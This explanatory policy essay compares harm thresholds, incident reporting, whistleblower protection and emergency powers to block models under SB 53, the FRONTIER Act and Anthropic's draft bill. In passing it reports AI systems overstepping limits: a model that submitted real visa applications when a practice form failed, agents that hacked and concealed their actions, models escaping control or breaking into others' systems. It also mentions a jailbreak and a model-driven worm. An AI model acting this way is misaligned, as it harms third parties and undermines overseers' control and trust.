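Under US law, a nuclear plant's operator gives up some legal defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and victims no longer have to prove negligence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criteria cover radiation and damage outside the plant, and include thresholds such as five people killed or hospitalized, or $5 million in losses. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is usually said not to have qualified, although part of the reactor core melted and it is still the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant.

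People who lived nearby could still sue, and regulators still made major changes to operator training and emergency planning. The numeric criteria affected how victims could claim compensation but did not determine whether anyone studied the accident. This is a decent precedent for using a high threshold for one legal purpose, but a poor one for using the same threshold to decide which dangers a developer must assess, which incidents it must report and which warnings an employee can safely give.

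The accident at Three Mile Island also followed a near miss. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misjudged how much cooling water the reactor had. The plant was running at low power and had little damage. About 18 months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators who had not heard about the Ohio incident made much the same mistake.

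### Warnings from employees

Employees may notice a danger before there is any incident to report. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. If a danger breaks no law, the act protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not be serious enough to report to the government, even if the developer was doing nothing about it. (Two serious injuries on top of the 49 deaths would be enough.) By comparison, New York's existing whistleblower protections cover significant harm to even one person.

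The gap is clearest for loss of control. Suppose an engineer believes that a model running warehouse robots could escape its developer's control and kill ten workers. If it did, the developer would have to report the incident after the first death, and any employee could report a failure to do so. But SB 53 does not protect the engineer for warning the state about the danger before anyone dies, because ten deaths fall below the law's threshold.

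The engineer may have other options. If the developer had promised in its framework to guard against such accidents and wasn't doing so, the engineer could report that as a violation of the act. California's general whistleblower law would also protect a report that the company was breaking workplace safety rules. In both cases the engineer has to identify a violation, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that new AI risks often don't involve a clear one.

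The threshold may also discourage employees whose concerns qualify. The "reasonable cause" test is fairly generous, but someone who thinks an accident could hurt from 5 to 200 people may not want to risk their job on how a court would judge that estimate. The anonymous reporting channel that large developers must set up has the same threshold for dangers that involve no violation of law, although employees need only act in good faith to use it.

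### Other laws and the problem of too many reports

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a definition of catastrophe doesn't make lesser harm acceptable. The act's duties add to those under other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI hack even though the company didn't have to report it under SB 53. The October 2026 theft from Binance was also a crime, whether or not it meets SB 53's definition.

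This answer is good for harms whose victims know what happened, but less convincing for near misses. An organization can't complain about a break-in it hasn't noticed, and it may have little reason to sue over one that does no damage. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but AI developers have no comparable duty to tell the public when their models escape.

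Other governments may learn of some incidents that California doesn't require developers to report. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, according to GovAI's September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Companies following the EU Code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving them (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

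The US government has also become more demanding. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, a White House task force said developers must immediately report incidents involving their models. But the detailed practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

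A broad duty to report could make serious cases harder to notice among minor ones, as the working group warned before SB 53 passed. Reportable incidents are also hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

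Anthropic's search shows how much the wording of a reporting rule matters, even when the rule needs no casualty figure. Its first scan of the 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for further review because of signs such as public web addresses. If developers had to report every sign of internet access, officials could never read all the reports, but a rule covering only unauthorized access to another organization's systems would have produced four reports from the same search.

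Aviation officials handle a large volume of reports by running several systems. Wei and Heim note that the Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's database. Wei and Heim also warn that the same system can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people are less willing to describe their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. GovAI would require developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, but would also try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

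In their Carnegie report, Ziosi, Singer and their coauthors list how to sort incident information among California's important early choices, and say the state must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

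Wider reporting by frontier developers would still miss incidents involving smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The coverage thresholds would exclude many such models even if legislators removed the harm threshold.

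Legislators could expand incident reporting without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. If they restored the July 2025 list, OpenAI would probably have to report a case like the Hugging Face hack, because deception would be reportable even without a forecast of catastrophe. But the July list would probably not cover Anthropic's four break-ins, since the models didn't hide what they were doing and there is no known injury or financial damage. The state would need something like GovAI's duty to report near misses to cover those.

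## When the number limits the government's power to stop a model

Under SB 53, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk in its model has to write about it but can still release the model. In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, nearly the same figures also help determine when the federal government can stop a release, so mistakes about whether a model meets the threshold become much more serious. A developer that wrongly places a harmless model above SB 53's threshold wastes some staff time on an assessment. Under a law that lets the government block releases, an official who makes the same mistake could cost a company billions of dollars in sales, and one who wrongly places a dangerous model below the threshold may have no power to stop it.

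### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order when a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The number is part of the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk", which is almost the same as California's.

The process could begin with a licensed verifier, which very large developers must hire. If the verifier decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including a small one that has no verifier.

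Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the first order is provisional and requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there isn't time. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the decision.

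A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can replace it with a final order only while it is in force. A company that waited until the tenth day to ask for a hearing might therefore leave the Secretary five days to issue the final order. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

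Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. After that, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, a judge can uphold the Secretary's decision even if it wasn't the best one, as long as it was reasoned and based on the evidence. The model stays blocked during the lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise.

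An order can restrict a model without stopping it completely. The Secretary could, for example, leave a model on sale but limit its help with virology to customers whose identities the company has checked. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The words "present or impending" in the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk can be read in two ways. Read literally, "present" describes the risk, so a model that could help a terrorist today poses an imminent catastrophic risk even if no terrorist is planning anything. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing to "foreseeable and material". A court might instead decide that Congress meant "imminent" in its ordinary sense and require evidence that the harm itself was close. Officials could then block far fewer models, even with the same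 figure of 50 people.

### The steps in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill begins similarly. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

After that, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. According to Hashim, it would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public."

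The draft also covers fewer kinds of disaster. The risk has to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The list omits chemical weapons, so a model that could help someone kill 200 people with a nerve agent might meet the definition in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but the government couldn't block it under Anthropic's draft.

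Who decides whether a model meets the threshold can matter more than the number. In the earlier example, experts think an accident would harm about 30 people, with a one-in-three chance of harming more than 50. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could conclude that one in three was high enough, and a court would probably accept that conclusion if the reasoning was sound. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to reach that conclusion independently, after hearing the company's experts argue that the likely toll was below the threshold. The judge would also have to consider what the company and its customers would lose.

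### The dispute in October 2026

News coverage of the leaked draft focused on the number. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) had both figures in its headline. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics called the proposal autocratic because it let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".

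California's legislators had chosen the figures a year earlier, without publishing a reason for them. The consultant Mark Neely (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. But Neely also thought that companies tend to propose tests they can pass, and that the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" would matter more than the figures.

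People who work on AI policy were angrier about the rest of the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticized the lack of licensing for evaluators. Hashim made both objections and also objected that the law would be hard to strengthen later. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

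Hashim did find some things in the draft better than in the FRONTIER Act, including its security requirements and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research.

Most of these objections have nothing to do with the number, as a comparison with the FRONTIER Act makes clear:

| Objection | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is too high | Applies | Applies |
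| Officials must win in court before they can stop a model | Applies | Does not apply, because the order comes first |
| The court must consider the harm from blocking a model, but not from leaving it available | Applies | Does not apply |
| Evaluators need no license | Applies | Does not apply |
| Developers choose their own evaluators | Applies | Applies, but they must choose a licensed one |
| Federal law overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Applies | Applies to new duties on developers |
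| States can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Applies | Has no such ban |

Anyone who prefers the FRONTIER Act must have reasons other than the figures. The last row was especially important to Calvin, who thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a frontier model than it is now. Without either bill, a state legislature can still pass a law letting its courts suspend dangerous models.

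Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", TechSpot reported. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then gave a longer reply, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and answers point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and didn't excuse companies from liability. He still thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking a model in an emergency while guarding against abuse, and he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody used the power. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still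 set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

He also said the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. It left out ideas from chief executive Dario Amodei's recent essay on pacing the development of frontier AI, partly because the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

Mowshowitz described the threshold as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted it lower, and the industry, which wanted it higher. He thought the complaint that it was too high had always been valid, but was easier to make now that there were real examples, such as the Hugging Face hack. His main objection was to the court procedure. He argued that an AI disaster might be impossible to undo, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

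### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators matter more under a law that lets the government block a model, because officials may have little other evidence. Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluator a company picks would probably be the government's only observer inside that company.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

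The FRONTIER Act would require each verifier to submit a plan describing its tests and methods. An official could license the verifier only after finding the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. The verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

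The bill doesn't fully solve the problem of pay, because developers would still hire their own verifiers. It leaves the details of conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic had suggested stronger remedies than either bill contains, including a common industry fund to pay evaluators, official ratings of their work, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would address Bullock's objection most directly, since an evaluator couldn't win more work by being lenient.

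### Whether a number restrains officials

Anthropic had recent reasons to worry about officials acting arbitrarily. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the Defense Department from treating the company as a supply chain risk, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In June, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both models soon after releasing them. Techdirt reported that a jailbreak (a way around the models' safeguards) prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it.

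No official had to show that more than 50 people were in danger. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to act first, called this kind of intervention "terrible" and "ad hoc". He thought it had damaged relations with US allies and made American technology look unreliable. He thought a formal procedure would be much better.

A fixed number restrains some abuses. If a Secretary of Commerce wanted to punish a company because its chatbot had embarrassed the president, the Secretary would have to describe a plausible disaster with more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in property damage, which would be difficult without evidence of danger. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Secretary to provide a written explanation and to send Congress the order within three days.

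A pretext involving biological weapons would be much easier to invent. A pandemic would harm far more than 50 people, so the number wouldn't protect a developer. Anthropic already treats some of its models as able to help with known biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low. A hostile Secretary could announce that the safeguards weren't good enough. If "present" describes the risk, as the literal reading suggests, the company would have to argue that the risk wasn't material, and the bill sets no probability threshold for a material risk. The company would then depend on the hearing and the courts for protection.

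Officials might also avoid the test. The FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit applies only when officials act wholly or substantially on that ground. An official who imposed export controls and cited competition with China might not have to meet the test.

Anthropic's draft may leave the same gap. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it didn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the draft wouldn't have prevented the action that shut off Fable 5.

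### When proof comes too late

Critics of the court procedure have a strong argument that it is too slow. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophic attack in the next 90 days, with every day equally likely. If the Commerce Department takes 10 days to prepare its case and the court takes 20 days to decide, a third of that risk, or a 1-in-30 chance of an attack, falls before the court can block the model. A provisional order on the first day would avoid most of that risk, although it wouldn't help if the attackers already had what they needed.

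The problem is worse for open-weight models. The government can block one effectively only before its release, because nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. But an attacker might need a year to use what they learned from the model. If officials have to prove that the harm itself is imminent, they can't meet the test until after the release, when an order is nearly useless.

Cimino compared Anthropic's approach to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Both comparisons support a less demanding test than the draft's. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court to stop a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, even if only one worker is at risk. As Mowshowitz noted, the court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The Toxic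 Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, requires officials to judge whether a chemical is an imminent hazard without considering costs.

These laws also define "imminent" more usefully. Harm is imminent if it could happen before the government's slower, ordinary procedures could prevent it. This definition would let officials act before an open-weight model is released, even if an attack was a year away, because no ordinary procedure could prevent the harm once the model was public.

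However, closing one dangerous workshop costs far less than shutting off a model that millions of people use, which is a reason to demand more evidence before blocking a model. Suppose a model earns $50 billion a year. Blocking it for 45 days would cost about $6.2 billion in sales. By the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, that equals about 430 deaths. If the order reduced the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points, it would be worth that cost only if the attack would kill more than about 4,300 people. (Lost sales aren't the same as the cost to society, because some customers could switch to another model while others would lose more than they had been paying.)

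Suppose the Secretary only restricted the model's help with virology, at a cost of $50 million over the same period. With the same 10-point reduction, the order would be worthwhile for an attack that killed about 35 people. So a threshold of 50 victims is too high for a small restriction, and it may be far too low for shutting off a whole model. The FRONTIER Act would allow both kinds of order but has the same threshold for each.

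A high threshold can still let officials act before a disaster, because they can use near misses as evidence of what a model might do next. The Hugging Face hack was far below the threshold, but an official could point to the agents' coordination and concealment and argue that the same model might do much more damage to a hospital or a power company. A court would ask only whether that forecast was reasonable under the FRONTIER Act, but would have to agree with it under Anthropic's draft.

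### "Significant risk of catastrophic harm"

Four months before the leak, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the power to block models in looser terms. It says that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring the harm to be imminent. It also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power." The accompanying framework recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic probably still had the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in mind.

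The framework listed several ways to use this power without committing Anthropic to one. An agency might have to sue before it could restrict a model, as in the later draft. But in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, the framework would also have allowed temporary restrictions that expired after a set period unless a court upheld them. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted, and Anthropic could have added it to the draft without changing the number.

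Another option, which the framework calls "cabined discretion", would have let the agency act only if it found one of four violations, not on its own view of the risk. One was that the developer or an independent evaluator had found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards. The other three were missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, and an evaluator without enough time or access.

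An official can check the last three without forecasting the number of victims. If a developer gave its evaluator two days with a model when the work needed two months, the agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. The developer would have trouble disputing the shortfall by choosing a different baseline or dividing one attack into 30 incidents, and an official would have trouble inventing it. But a developer could complete every report, hire a qualified but overly optimistic evaluator, and still release a dangerous model. Under cabined discretion, an agency that disagreed with the evaluator about the danger would have no grounds to act.
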